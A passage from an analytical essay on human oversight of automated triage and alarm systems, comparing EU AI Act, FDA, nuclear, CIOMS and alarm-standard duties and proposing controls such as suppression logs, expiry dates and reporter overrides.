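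ISA-18.2 also rates an average of about six alarms an hour as likely to be acceptable for one operator, and about 12 as the most that one can manage. These figures suit a control room better than a queue of reports, but neither the AI Act articles nor the FDA classification gives comparable workload figures.

### Duties by overseer

| Text | Applies from | Reviewer of an item | Auditor of the ranking | Owner of the cut-off |
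|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Can override; must have training and support | General monitoring, with no sampling of low scores | Not covered |
| US radiology class | February 2018 | Reads every scan as usual | Manufacturer's tests before sale | Not covered at the hospital |
| US nuclear rules | 1970 | No specific role | General audits of the quality programme | Not covered |
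| CIOMS guidance | 2025 (voluntary) | Checks the program's output | Can extend to all low-scored reports | Left to the organisation |
| Alarm standards | 2009 (voluntary) | Responds to alarms; may shelve them briefly | Monitoring and periodic audits | Formal review of changes |

Of the three roles, the owner of the cut-off gets the least attention, although that person decides how many items nobody will read. Only the alarm standards deal with the job directly, and they were designed for fixed limits on temperatures and pressures, where an engineer can work out which alarms a change will silence. With a learned model, the owner would need figures from an auditor before changing the cut-off.

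### Four controls and the evidence for them

In addition to random audits and maximum waiting times, four controls would extend the alarm standards' approach to other kinds of triage. The evidence for these four comes mainly from accidents and simulations, because none of the randomised trials tested them.

The simplest safeguard is a log of suppressed items that records the time, the rule or score responsible, and the original content. Such a log might have helped staff at Guam and NHTSA notice sooner what their systems were withholding. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose, because seven years passed between the police report on the Cobalt's ignition switch and GM's recall. A log is also useful only if someone studies it, and nobody studied the FAA's data on helicopter encounters near Washington.

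An expiry date on each suppression would have forced an earlier decision about Guam's "temporary" settings. But a short limit is not always safe, as Tuttle and colleagues' simulation of muted sepsis alerts showed. A marked rise in the score should probably end the suppression early, though this would bring back some nuisance alerts.

Requiring approval for changes to a cut-off gives only limited protection, since FAA staff reportedly approved the Guam settings. An approver needs to see roughly how many serious cases the new cut-off would miss, as well as the hours it would save. Approval should also be quick enough that people don't keep a bad setting because of the delay. Suitable sepsis cut-offs differed widely between hospitals, so a hospital may have to change its supplier's default to keep patients safe.

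The fourth control lets the person who files a report insist that someone read it, whatever its score, because a nurse at the bedside may know things that her short report leaves out. The New Orleans filter for crash calls gives callers a similar option. None of the texts in the table gives a reporter this right. EU data-protection law lets people demand human intervention in some fully automated decisions about themselves, but when a nurse reports a faulty pump, the decision is not about her.

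The value of letting people insist that staff read their reports depends on how well they judge their own cases. In the example with five serious reports among 9,000 unread ones, suppose that 2% of people with harmless reports insist and 20% of those with serious ones do. Staff would read about 181 extra reports, which would take 45 hours at 15 minutes each, and find one serious case on average. A random sample of 181 reports would contain 0.1 serious cases on average. If everyone insisted, the triage would stop working, so an organisation would need to track how often people use the option. Requiring a review also doesn't guarantee action, as Washington's controllers found when they proposed moving Route 4.

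### Blame without time or information

One objection to oversight duties is that they can give a person the blame for an error without giving them the means to prevent it. If NHTSA's first screener or Norfolk Southern's lone analyst had worked under a rule that made a named person responsible for overseeing the system, there would have been someone to blame, but the warning could still have gone unnoticed. A reviewer who sees only flagged items is even less likely to catch a case the software didn't flag.

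Article 26 of the AI Act requires "necessary support" for human oversight but leaves organisations free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum time per item. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on the software's provider and does not adequately address design and working context as causes of the bias. Being aware of automation bias may not help much with missed cases, judging by Skitka's attempt to train students against it. IAPP reports that firms asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

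Defenders of the duty can reply that the Act places it on organisations rather than individual reviewers. An employer that allowed under a minute per complaint, as NHTSA did, would struggle to show it had provided the necessary support, and a reviewer could cite the article when asking for more time. Leaving oversight unassigned is also dangerous, as NHTSA's lapsed monitoring of the Cobalt's air bags showed.

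This reply is sound, but it depends on someone being able to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish this. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that an override button exists than to confirm that a tired reviewer would press it at the right moment.

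Some of the evidence can be measured, however. An inspector could compare the number of items per shift with the time a proper reading takes, check that reviewers can open the original record as well as the score, and plant known serious cases to see how many the reviewers catch. The EU's pending technical standards could require such figures before the duties begin in December 2027. Without them, the objection will hold for many workplaces that comply on paper.
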